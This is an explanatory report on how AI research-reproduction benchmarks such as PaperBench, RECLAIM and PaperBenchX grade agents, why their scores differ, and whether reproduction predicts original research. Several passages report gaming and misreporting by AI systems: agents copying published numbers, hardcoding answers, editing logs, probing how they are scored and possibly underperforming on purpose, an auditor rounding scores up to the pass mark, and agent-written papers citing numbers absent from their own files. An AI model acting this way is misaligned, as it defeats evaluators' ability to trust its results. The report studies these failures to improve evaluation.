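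## How are attempts graded, and how can the grade be wrong?

Benchmark designers grade reproductions in three main ways. A program can compare the agent's answers with an answer key, a language model can mark the submission against a rubric, or a language model can investigate how the agent got its result. Every method lets some wrong results through, and the errors don't always cancel out over many papers.

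### Checking answers with a program

CORE-Bench, BixBench3 and Collider-Bench grade attempts with a program that compares numbers, which is cheap to run and gives the same submission the same grade every time. The designers have to specify the right answer in advance, and a small mistake, such as a rounding rule that is too strict, can make the program reject correct work. The program also checks only the answer, so agents could pass some CORE-Bench tasks by taking shortcuts.

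A program can also check the wrong features of an answer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a scorer that checked the form of the submitted data and the agent's description of it, but never compared the values with the true ones. A set of invented records earned 98.7% of the points, the same score as the correct records.

One possible safeguard is to check that every number in an agent's report also appears in the files its experiments produced. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on papers that agents had written about open research problems. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In the bird example, an agent might report the network's accuracy on its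 training recordings as its accuracy on the test recordings. The check accepted 87–95% of such numbers.

A stricter program also compared the text around each number with the labels in the files, and 78 of its 85 approvals were correct. But it approved only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of those it did not approve were traceable too. A language model given the same evidence approved more of the valid claims than the program did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

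### How PaperBench's judge works

A language model can grade work that has no single right answer, such as code meant to implement a method. The judge that Starace and colleagues built for PaperBench grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. It gets the paper, the author's clarifications, some neighbouring requirements and the relevant files from the submission. If the submission is too long for the model to read at once, the model first ranks the files by relevance, and the judge sees at most the top ten. The judge then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 1 or a 0.

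This procedure can fail correct work if the judge never sees the file containing the decisive function. It can also pass code with a subtle bug, because the judge can't run anything to check. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls such judges passive because they must decide from a fixed set of evidence.

To measure the judge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues created JudgeEval, a set of partial reproductions of five papers. They wrote some from scratch and adapted others from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and their grades served as the answer key for scoring the judges. The judge scored an F1 of 0.83 when running on o3-mini.

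### What F1 measures

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, and recall is the share of the requirements actually met that the judge passes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a submission meets 50 of 100 equally weighted requirements, and three judges grade it.

| Judge | Requirements passed | Of these, actually met | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score given |
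|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 44 | 73% | 88% | 0.80 | 60% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 50% |
| C | 40 | 36 | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 40% |

All three judges have the same F1, but only B gives the right total score, because its 20 mistakes, ten in each direction, cancel out. A is too lenient and C is too strict. F1 therefore measures how well a judge grades individual requirements, but not whether its total scores are too high or too low.

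The o3-mini judge's F1 of 0.83 on JudgeEval is about two thirds of the way from random guessing (0.49) to perfect agreement. The larger model o1 reached 0.84, but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. It was therefore least reliable on code, which earned agents nearly all their credit in 2025.

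### Which errors average out

A score based on hundreds of decisions can be more accurate than the individual decisions. Suppose a judge gets each of n equally weighted requirements wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The random part of the error in the score then has a standard deviation of

√( e(1 − e) / n )

If e is 17%, the judge's error rate on JudgeEval, and n is 400, close to PaperBench's average, this is 1.9 percentage points for one paper and 0.4 for the average of 20 papers. The real figures are probably higher because errors on related requirements tend to occur together.

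Consistent leniency doesn't shrink in this way. If a submission meets a share p of its requirements, and the judge wrongly fails a share m of those and wrongly passes a share f of the rest, the expected score is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A longer rubric won't make the average grade more accurate, because this formula doesn't depend on the number of requirements. With p = 30%, m = 5% and f = 15%, the judge's grade averages 39% whether the rubric has 100 requirements or 10,000.

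A judge can distort scores even if it is wrong equally often about met and unmet requirements. If it fails 10% of met requirements and passes 10% of unmet ones, a true score of 20% becomes 26% and a true score of 80% becomes 74%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. The low score rises because most of that submission's requirements are unmet, which gives the judge more chances to pass one by mistake than to fail one by mistake. The high score falls for the opposite reason.

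### Leniency can differ between agents

If a judge were equally lenient toward every agent, the ranking would usually stay the same. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge regrade 30 submissions, it passed twice as many as the first judge but ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on software fixes with test results. The judges accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents, probably because a better agent's mistakes look more plausible. A developer that relies on such a judge may overestimate how much a new model has improved.

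PaperBench's judge also seems to make more errors on some submissions than on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 3.2% overall on PaperBench, so the judge can't have wrongly passed more than a few percent of the unmet requirements by weight. On JudgeEval's submissions, however, the judge got 17% of its decisions wrong. Nearly correct work is much harder to grade than obviously unfinished work.

Correcting scores for a judge's known error rates can increase the error if those rates were measured on an older agent. In Li's comparisons of successive agent versions, it raised the error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends having people check a sample of the current agents' work instead, but grading a single reproduction attempt can take an expert tens of hours.

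Repeating the grading helps only with random errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,458 yes-or-no decisions about research reports and coding sessions. Taking the majority of three to five votes by the same model improved accuracy, but further votes added little because the model repeated its other errors each time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly reports that repeated grading of essays made the grades more consistent but not more valid.

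It is less clear whether a panel of different models would do better. Peng and colleagues compared three leading models and found that their errors overlapped by only about 16–21%, which suggests that such models could correct one another. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that language models repeated more than 85% of the most confident mistakes made by two simpler grading models, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Most tasks in that study used graded scales and short texts, while Peng and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions about long texts. Neither study covered reproductions of papers, so benchmark developers would have to test their own panels against human grades.

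The choice of grading model may matter less when the rubric is very specific. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), cheap models graded exam answers almost exactly as expensive ones did, provided they had a rubric with the official answers. But *MBABench-2.0* (2026) found that a stronger judge was stricter when grading spreadsheet-building tasks, which are closer to reproducing a paper than exam questions are.

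### How RECLAIM's auditor works

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 as an auditor that can look for evidence itself. It has access to the agent's files, logs and transcript, and it can run commands and write its own scripts for up to 25 rounds. It is instructed to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims, trace each reported number to the command that produced it, and check that the experiment used the right data and settings. If a doubt remains, it can recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

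A short program turns the auditor's score out of 10 into a verdict. The program sets the score to zero if the auditor reports a serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, writing the answer into the code as a constant, or reporting a different quantity instead of the target. Fifty-five attempts received a zero for such violations or for reports that contradicted their own evidence.

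*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) suggests, with good reason, that language models should only list what they find and that a program should calculate the verdict. It describes an auditor that rounded its average score up just far enough to reach the pass mark in 17 of 23 cases. The auditor also failed to lower its scores as the rubric required when it had correctly identified a critical problem.

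RECLAIM follows this advice only in part, because the auditor still chooses the score when there is no serious violation. Of the 73 attempts that counted as reproductions, 52 scored exactly 8, the pass mark. The rubric defines an 8 as meeting the target with minor caveats, so these results aren't necessarily doubtful. But the benchmark's success rates depend heavily on which caveats the auditor considers minor.

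The auditor also relies on the logs in the agent's evidence folder. Agents had permission to edit these logs, and Salunkhe and colleagues had no check that would detect edits. PaperBench's clean run protects better against false records because it produces new outputs, although PaperBench's judge can't investigate them as freely as the auditor can. A benchmark could have an auditor investigate the outputs of a clean run, but this would require running every experiment again.

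### Why 0.82 and 0.83 are not the same achievement

To test the auditor, three people graded the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 against their grades was 0.82. Only one person graded each attempt, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

Salunkhe and colleagues compare this figure with PaperBench's 0.83, but the two figures describe different decisions. PaperBench's judge checks whether a submission meets one requirement, so a mistake usually changes the paper's score by a few points or less. RECLAIM's auditor checks whether the agent reproduced the paper's chosen result, so a mistake turns a failure into a success or the reverse.

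How to interpret an F1 score also depends on the share of attempts that succeed, because F1 ignores the failures that both graders recognise. Most RECLAIM attempts are failures. If the human graders accepted 73 attempts, as the auditor did, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted about 60 of the same attempts and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. They would disagree on about 26 of the 396 attempts and agree on 93%, compared with 83% of decisions on JudgeEval. Accepting half of the attempts at random would give an F1 of about 0.27.

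By this estimate, the auditor grades most attempts correctly, but a human grader would reject about 13 of the 73 attempts it marked as successes. These errors matter for the smallest groups in RECLAIM's results, where an agent's whole score comes from two or three successes.

### Earning points without doing the work

Starace and colleagues disqualified ten PaperBench runs for using forbidden web pages. Six were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. More runs could have broken the rule, because the monitoring program would miss a copy of the original paper's code at an address that isn't on the blacklist.

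Copied results are harder to catch because a script that prints the published accuracy can get through the clean run. PaperBench's judge doesn't see most of the source code when it grades a result leaf, so it might accept the printed number. It does see the code when it grades the other two types of leaf, so the trick should fail there. RECLAIM's auditor has a better chance of noticing because it can trace the number to the line that printed it.

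Hidden rubrics guard against agents exploiting the grading criteria, which is a realistic risk. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had tried to find out how they were being scored. Loopholes in the grading matter even more if a developer uses the judge's grades as a training reward, because the model can then learn to exploit those loopholes.

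Starace and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, that an agent might deliberately do badly. Clean runs and hidden rubrics don't reveal this, because a deliberate failure can look just like an ordinary one.

### Papers the model has already seen

A model that memorized the authors' code in training doesn't need to open a forbidden page, and its logs may show nothing unusual. This contamination is a growing problem for PaperBench because the original code for almost all of its papers is online, and models released in late 2026 have had much more opportunity to train on it than models released in early 2025.

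Memorized code wouldn't earn full marks because, according to Starace and colleagues, the original authors' code often covers only part of the paper, contains bugs and lacks the script that PaperBench requires. But code leaves carry more than half of the credit, so remembering even part of that code could raise a score considerably.

One defence against contamination is to keep some papers private. OpenAI has a held-out set for its own use. If a model did much better on the public papers than on private ones of similar difficulty, it would probably be contaminated. Other groups can't make this comparison unless they build their own private set.

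Any benchmark can use recent papers to guard against memorization, but this works only for models whose training data ends before the papers and their code appeared. RECLAIM's first edition doesn't guarantee this. Papers without public code offer some protection even with newer models, which can't have memorized the original implementation but may have seen someone else's. Salunkhe and colleagues say that a memorized installation procedure often fails on their unusual hardware. But they acknowledge that their auditor would count a memorized repair as a genuine success, which could inflate scores on papers with released code.

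## Why does one test report 93% and another 14%?

In August 2026, Qwen, the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, reported a score of 93.0 on "PaperBench" for its new model, Qwen3.8-Max. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in *PaperBenchX* by fully reproducing 14.0% of the tasks. Despite the similar names, the two scores measure different things. The 93.0 is the average share of code requirements, by weight, that a language model considered met after reading the code without running it. The 14.0% is the share of tasks on which the agent's work, rerun from scratch, earned more than 90% of the credit.

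Qwen3.8-Max also took the *PaperBenchX* test, where it earned 46.8% of the credit on average and fully reproduced 5 of the 93 tasks (5.4%). Changing the test lowered this one model's score by 46 points, and counting only complete reproductions lowered it by another 41, so the gap isn't due to Qwen's model being better than OpenAI's.

### What the 93% measures

Qwen's results table has a row labeled only "PaperBench", with scores of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for the older Qwen3.7-Max. According to a footnote, the scores come from the BasicAgent scaffold in Code-Dev mode, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Each score averages three runs of up to 12 hours. Code-Dev grades only the code, so the models didn't have to reproduce any results or submit a program that runs.

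This information easily gets lost when other people copy a score. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only one model in its PaperBench ranking, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with a score of 63.5% that Moonshot reported itself. The site describes PaperBench as a test that includes running experiments and reproducing results, and it doesn't mention Code-Dev. But the score is probably a Code-Dev score, because it is close to Qwen3.7-Max's Code-Dev score and far above the full scores that other groups published in 2026. A reader who took it for a full score would wrongly conclude that Kimi K2.5 was far ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which came out months later.

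### Full PaperBench scores from 2026

Few full scores are available from 2026, and they are much lower. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included three PaperBench papers in their study of how well agents manage time. They ran the submitted scripts and graded all three types of requirement. GPT-6 Astra averaged 40.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 31.8%. The 29.87% that Liu and colleagues reported for CLEAR in November is also a full score.

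GPT-5.6 Sol appears in all three tests, so its scores show how much depends on what is being counted:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench Code-Dev, reported by Qwen | Code requirements met, by weight | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| PaperBench, three papers, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | All requirements met, by weight | 31.8% | Not tested |
| *PaperBenchX*, average credit | All requirements met, by weight | 55.1% | 46.8% |
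| *PaperBenchX*, full reproductions | Tasks with more than 90% of the credit | 9.7% | 5.4% |

Code that looked right but didn't work can't fully explain the drop from 90.5% to 31.8%. Code carries somewhat more than half of the weight in PaperBench's rubrics, say 55%, so a submission that met 90.5% of the code requirements and nothing else would score about 50% on an average paper. Since GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below that, its code probably also earned less credit than in Qwen's test.

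One likely reason is that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for between five minutes and 3.3 hours, while Qwen's test had a limit of 12 hours. The three papers may also have been harder than average, or the judge may have been stricter. Astra's score is based on only four graded runs out of nine, and Fable's on seven.

The same study also tested models on 12 tasks from the repaired CORE-Bench. Fable 5.1 solved none in 36 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8.3% and Astra 34.3%. Yet Nadgir and colleagues had found that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could solve all 39 tasks in that benchmark, so an unlucky choice of 12 tasks can't explain such low scores. Some runs were very short, but there was probably also a problem with how the study set up or graded the tasks. The PaperBench scores could be too low for similar reasons.

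Astra's 40.1% is not directly comparable to the 41.4% that the best human attempts averaged in 2025. The human figure is the best of three attempts after 48 hours, and the two studies used different judges and may have used different papers.

### Why a code score can't be converted into a full score

Starace and colleagues compared the two versions of PaperBench for one model, o1, and found a correlation of 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, so differences in the Code-Dev score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. They also fitted a line to the data:

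full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

From o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 got. From Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0%, it predicts 47%, but there is no good reason to believe that number, because the line describes how o1's results varied and nobody has shown that other models follow it. A score of 93% is also far above o1's usual range. None of o1's attempts in 12-hour runs earned more than 55% on the full test.

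The rubric's weights show the problem more directly. If code carries 55% of the weight, a model with 93% on the code requirements gets 51% on the full test even if nothing runs. The line predicts less than that. Using it amounts to assuming that a newer model is as bad at running experiments as o1 was, and a full test would be needed to check that. If every experiment ran and every result matched, the same model would get 96%. A Code-Dev score of 93% is therefore compatible with a full score between about 51% and 96%, assuming that the model writes equally good code in both tests and the judge grades it the same way.

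### Average credit and complete success

Even when graders run the code, an agent can earn most of the credit and rarely finish a paper. Suppose a reproduction has ten equally important steps, and an agent gets each of them right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average credit is 90%, but it gets all ten right only

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

of the time. With twenty steps, the average is still 90%, but the agent completes everything in only 12% of its attempts. A developer could truthfully advertise this agent with either number.

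The scores also depend on the definition of "complete". The 90% threshold in *PaperBenchX* lets an agent make a few mistakes on a long task. The median task has 38 requirements, so if they all had equal weight, an agent could miss three and still pass. An agent that met each requirement 90% of the time would pass 46% of such tasks, compared with 2% if it had to meet all 38.

The requirements in a task aren't independent. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1% of the credit on average. If it had met each of 38 requirements independently with that probability, its chance of passing a task would have been less than one in 100,000, but it passed 13 of 93. If it had always met either all of a task's requirements or none, it would have passed about 59% of the tasks. Its actual rate of 14% lies in between because an agent that sets up a simulation correctly is more likely to get the later steps right too. The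 strength of this dependence differs between tests, so nobody can calculate the full reproduction rate from the average credit alone.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven tasks, although their average credit ranged from 52.5% to 40.8%. Qwen3.8-Max had more average credit than GLM-5.3 (46.8%) but fully reproduced two fewer tasks. The full reproduction rate is more relevant to someone who needs a paper's result.

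### Materials, field and time

Scores also depend on what the agent receives. In the psychology study described earlier, agents reproduced about 30 percentage points more of the targets when they had the authors' code. How the material is organized may matter too. *The Last Human-Written Paper* tested agents on 15 papers, with a baseline set of materials and with a package designed for AI agents. They did better with the package on eight papers, equally well on five and worse on two (p = 0.028). That experiment's scores aren't directly comparable with PaperBench's, because its hard tasks count three times as much as its easy ones.

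*PaperBenchX* gives an agent more to start with than PaperBench does, including a starter folder for its submission. But the agent also has to operate specialist simulators, so the extra help doesn't necessarily make the test easier.

The mix of fields can change both the average score and the ranking. In *PaperBenchX*, average credit varied widely by field. GPT-6 Astra led in six of the twelve research areas, and Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 led in three each. The three models' overall averages are within about one point of each other, so a different selection of tasks could easily have put one of the Claude models first.

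Differences in time limits are harder to interpret. The median limit in *PaperBenchX* is 7 hours, so many of its tasks allow less time than Qwen's 12 hours, but more time doesn't always help. Across 18 benchmarks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that asking for about 16 times as much work left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks and raised it on about a quarter. But many of those tasks were exam questions or other short jobs, and an agent can do more with extra hours when reproducing a paper.

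The time limit on the submitted script can also affect scores. Under PaperBench's instructions to agents, the script may run for up to seven days on an A10, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko stopped it after four hours on a faster H100. Six of the 19 scripts reached this limit, and the judge graded whatever they had produced by then. Scripts from 2025 agents averaged 5.5 minutes, but newer agents seem to attempt much more of the computing, so a limit that hardly affected the older models may now lower scores.

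### Scaffold, judge and model

Even scores from the same test may come from different scaffolds. *ReproAgent*, for example, compares its own scaffold, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with published Code-Dev scores that other groups obtained with their own models, scaffolds and time limits. Any of these differences could explain a higher score. A second comparison uses Gemini 3 Flash in every scaffold, so it is much better evidence of whether the scaffold itself helps.

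The tests also use different models as judges. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used GPT-6 Luna, and Starace and colleagues used o3-mini. *PaperBenchX* combines automatic checks with grading by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the ten models tested, so it graded its own work and that of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. The automatic checks limit how much it could favour either of them, but an independent judge would be more convincing.

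Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had both GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI's older o3 grade two submissions. The judges agreed on 97% of the requirements, but Luna's total was 5.6 points lower for one submission and 0.7 points higher for the other. Differences this large could change the order at the top of Qwen's table, where 4.2 points separate the first three models.

A judge that overlooks mistakes can also inflate high scores. If a judge passed all of the correct code and half of the incorrect code, a model that met 86% of the requirements would score 93%. Qwen doesn't report its judge's error rate, so it is unclear how close Qwen3.8-Max's code is to perfect.

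A model's rank on one test may not carry over to another. In Qwen's table, Qwen3.8-Max is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is ahead of Claude Fable 5. *PaperBenchX* reverses the order, with average credit of 58.0% for Fable 5, 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. Fable 5's score includes some work by Opus 5, and the scaffold may also have affected the ranking, since Qwen3.8-Max ran in BasicAgent in one test and Claude Code in the other. But Qwen's own coding results include a test on which the model did best in Claude Code, so that scaffold isn't an obvious handicap. It seems more likely that writing code that follows a machine-learning paper and getting a valid result from a physical simulation are partly different skills.

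### What to check before comparing two scores

- Did the graders run the submitted code, or did a judge only read it?
- Is the score average credit or a share of complete reproductions, and what counted as complete?
- Which papers did the test use, how many, and from which fields?
- Did the agent receive code, data or working software along with the paper?
- How much time and computing power did the agent have, and how long could its final script run?
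- Did both tests use the same scaffold and the same judge?
- Which version of the model took the test, how many times, and did another model take over any tasks?

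## Does reproducing papers show that an agent can do original research?

Success at reproducing papers is good evidence that an agent can do the technical work of research, but weak evidence that it can do original research. In 2026, agents that could rerun nearly any well-packaged paper still wrote poor papers themselves. An agent can also improve on published work despite scoring low on reproduction. GPT-6 Astra improved on researchers' published code in almost half of one set of tasks but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks in *PaperBenchX*.

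### What the two kinds of work share

Reproducing a paper mostly involves work that original research also requires, such as reading technical papers and finding out why a number looks wrong. Starace and colleagues therefore take high scores on PaperBench as a sign that an agent could handle open-ended work.

Original research also includes reproducing other people's methods. The bird paper needed a second network, trained in the usual way, to show that its own training method was better. If that network had been trained badly, the rise from 81.0% to 84.2% might only have shown that the baseline was weak. An agent that can't rebuild other people's methods will have trouble proving that its own are better.

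### What the paper gives away

A published paper gives an agent the question, the method and the experiments that would count as evidence. The agent also knows that the method worked for somebody, which changes how it should react when an experiment fails.

Suppose an agent tests a method with a small, quick experiment. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the method works, d the chance that the test detects a method that works, and f the chance that it wrongly approves one that doesn't. If the test comes out negative, the probability that the method works after all is

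p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

Suppose d is 50% and f is 5%. For a method from a good paper, p might be 90%, and after the negative result it is still 83%, so the agent should suspect its own code and keep looking for the bug. For a new idea, p might be 20%, and the same result lowers it to 12%, so giving up looks reasonable. But an agent that always gives up at this point will discard half of its good ideas, because its test misses half of the methods that work.

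In original research, the agent has to judge whether its experiment was good enough to settle the question. When it reproduces a paper, it can make much of that judgment by comparing its result with the published number.

### Hiding the paper

*ResearchClawBench*, the test of rediscovery, withholds the paper but still gives the agent a good deal of help. Each of the 40 tasks includes data, literature and a description of what to find out. In one astronomy task, the agent has to use measurements of two black holes to work out which masses a hypothetical light particle could have, and the description names the kind of statistical framework to use. A language model grades the agent's report against a rubric based on the hidden paper. A score of 50 means the report matches the paper, and a higher score means it goes further.

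Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 21.5, the highest of the seven agents in the original tests. Taking the best agent's result on each task would raise the average only to about 25. By July 2026, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine had overtaken Claude Code on the leaderboard, but it could not reliably make new discoveries either, according to *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic’s Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026).

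The agents usually failed because they chose a different experiment from the paper's, produced evidence that didn't match, or missed the central finding. They rarely failed because their programs didn't run. In one task, they had to estimate how reliably a quantum computer had run random circuits. The best agent scored 27.45. It found that longer circuits were less reliable, the most obvious pattern in the data, but it skipped several cross-checks the rubric required and left out the model of how errors build up from individual operations.

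These scores may be somewhat too low. The rubric comes from a single paper, so an agent can lose points for a sound analysis that the paper didn't use. This is less of a concern in the quantum example, where the agent left out checks that a careful physicist would probably want with any approach.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much a paper helps an agent. It turned a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings into a project with seven stages, from the literature review to the write-up. In one version, the agent built each stage on its own earlier work. In the other, it started each stage with the paper's material for all the preceding stages. The general-purpose agents scored higher overall in the second version in every run.

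The project also had ten claims to establish. In the first round of runs, the systems reported success on as many as eight, but none met the criteria for more than four. All nine systems scored lower on carrying out experiments than on planning them. Planning may have been easier because the project description already contained the paper's core idea. These results come from one project and may not hold in other fields.

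### Beating the authors' code

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a higher target than reproduction in one respect. For 47 of their 48 tasks, in areas from databases to robotics, they took the code released with a computer science paper, deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write a replacement that outperformed the original.

The agent has five hours and no internet access. Whenever it submits a version, it gets a score on development tests. Its final version must meet a threshold on every measure in every hidden test. In a task on generating video, for example, the agent's code must run in at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes, with almost no loss of image quality.

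Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Each agent tried each task only once, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The ranking below it is unclear because two reports conflict. Mang and colleagues report that every other agent passed fewer than half of the tasks, but Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that two Gemini 4 models passed 26 each and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. Every agent in Mang and colleagues' paper failed the same 16 tasks.

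Some of these models had probably seen the deleted code in training, since many of the papers are several years old. That would help an agent but wouldn't be enough to pass a task that requires it to be faster than the original.

At least one agent, Muse Wonder 1.0, had an original idea. Its task involved a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the paper's version, every reply carries many values, although the user rarely needs any of them and never more than one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, a technique that some storage systems use to recover data from two failed disks. This made the replies much smaller without weakening privacy.

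The score hardly reflected this. GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher score for a far smaller saving, and Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra corrected a bias in the original method. It generated videos faster in every test, and they were better on average, but it failed because the image quality was too low in two clips.

So agents can improve on published research when somebody has already chosen the problem, found the part of the program that matters and defined what counts as better. The agent can then try something, check the score and try again. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a similar result from another test, in which the model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks after spending up to 12 hours improving a working program.

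### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no such score, using two papers under submission to the NeurIPS conference and not yet public. An agent got the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for model fees, and more money for GPUs. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which original authors then reviewed.

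The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, wrote papers on two questions. The first was whether developers could break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper scored 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

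Programming did not hold the agents back. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the scaffold, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. In the project on the alarm, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for offered no advantage, which one reviewer called a "proof by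 example" fallacy. As in the calculation above, the agent made the mistake of dropping ideas after weak tests came out negative, instead of improving the tests.

Both agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that was given only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

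Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They repeated the project on the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably doesn't explain the result. Stronger models have come out since, and they may not fail in the same way.

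In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample but older models. They gave three agents 13 broad computer science topics and collected 117 papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to a leading conference. But its judgments were poor, and it would have accepted about half of the human papers that the conference rejected.

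The scores fell when AI reviewers could also look at the code and logs. People then checked every paper and found numbers that didn't match the agent's own files in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, although such conferences accept roughly a third of submissions.

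Two of these agents had also taken the repaired version of CORE-Bench and *ResearchClawBench*, with the same models in the same developers' scaffolds:

| Agent | Rerunning: repaired CORE-Bench | Rediscovery: *ResearchClawBench* (50 matches the paper) | Original papers good enough for a top conference, according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 92.3% | 21.5 | 0 of 39 |
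| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 94.9% | 18.4 | 0 of 39 |

The columns use different scales, so the drop from one to the next can't be measured exactly. But a prediction from the CORE-Bench scores that these agents were nearly ready to do research would have been badly wrong. Rebuilding a paper's results without its code is closer to original research than rerunning the code, so it should better predict whether an agent can do original research. The evidence here can't show how much better, because these two agents have no comparable scores on a test of rebuilding.

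Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI.

### Inside a laboratory

Developers see how agents perform on real research tasks, which tend to be less tidy than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

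The agents' success rates varied widely around the average. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This casts some doubt on the idea that agents have mastered engineering and lack only judgement. Code for a company's live systems has to work with a lot of other software, so a program that works in isolation may still be useless there. By contrast, agents in Mang and colleagues' tests changed a few specified files and got a score for every attempt.

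Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably avoid those they expect an agent to get wrong, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents become more useful. This makes success rates harder to compare over time than scores on a fixed benchmark.

More importantly, a person has already decided that each of these tasks is worth doing. Even an agent that completed all of them might be unable to plan the project they belong to, though it could still make research much faster. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up AI research without being able to handle open-ended questions, and mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Reproduction scores are more relevant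 to forecasts of that kind of acceleration than to forecasts of independent AI scientists.

### Why reproduction is not a lower rung on a ladder

An AI system in 2026 may be able to do a more advanced research task and still fail at a more basic one, where the tasks run from rerunning papers to rebuilding them to doing original work.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof is original research by any ordinary standard, yet that month's leading models still failed most of the tasks in *PaperBenchX*.

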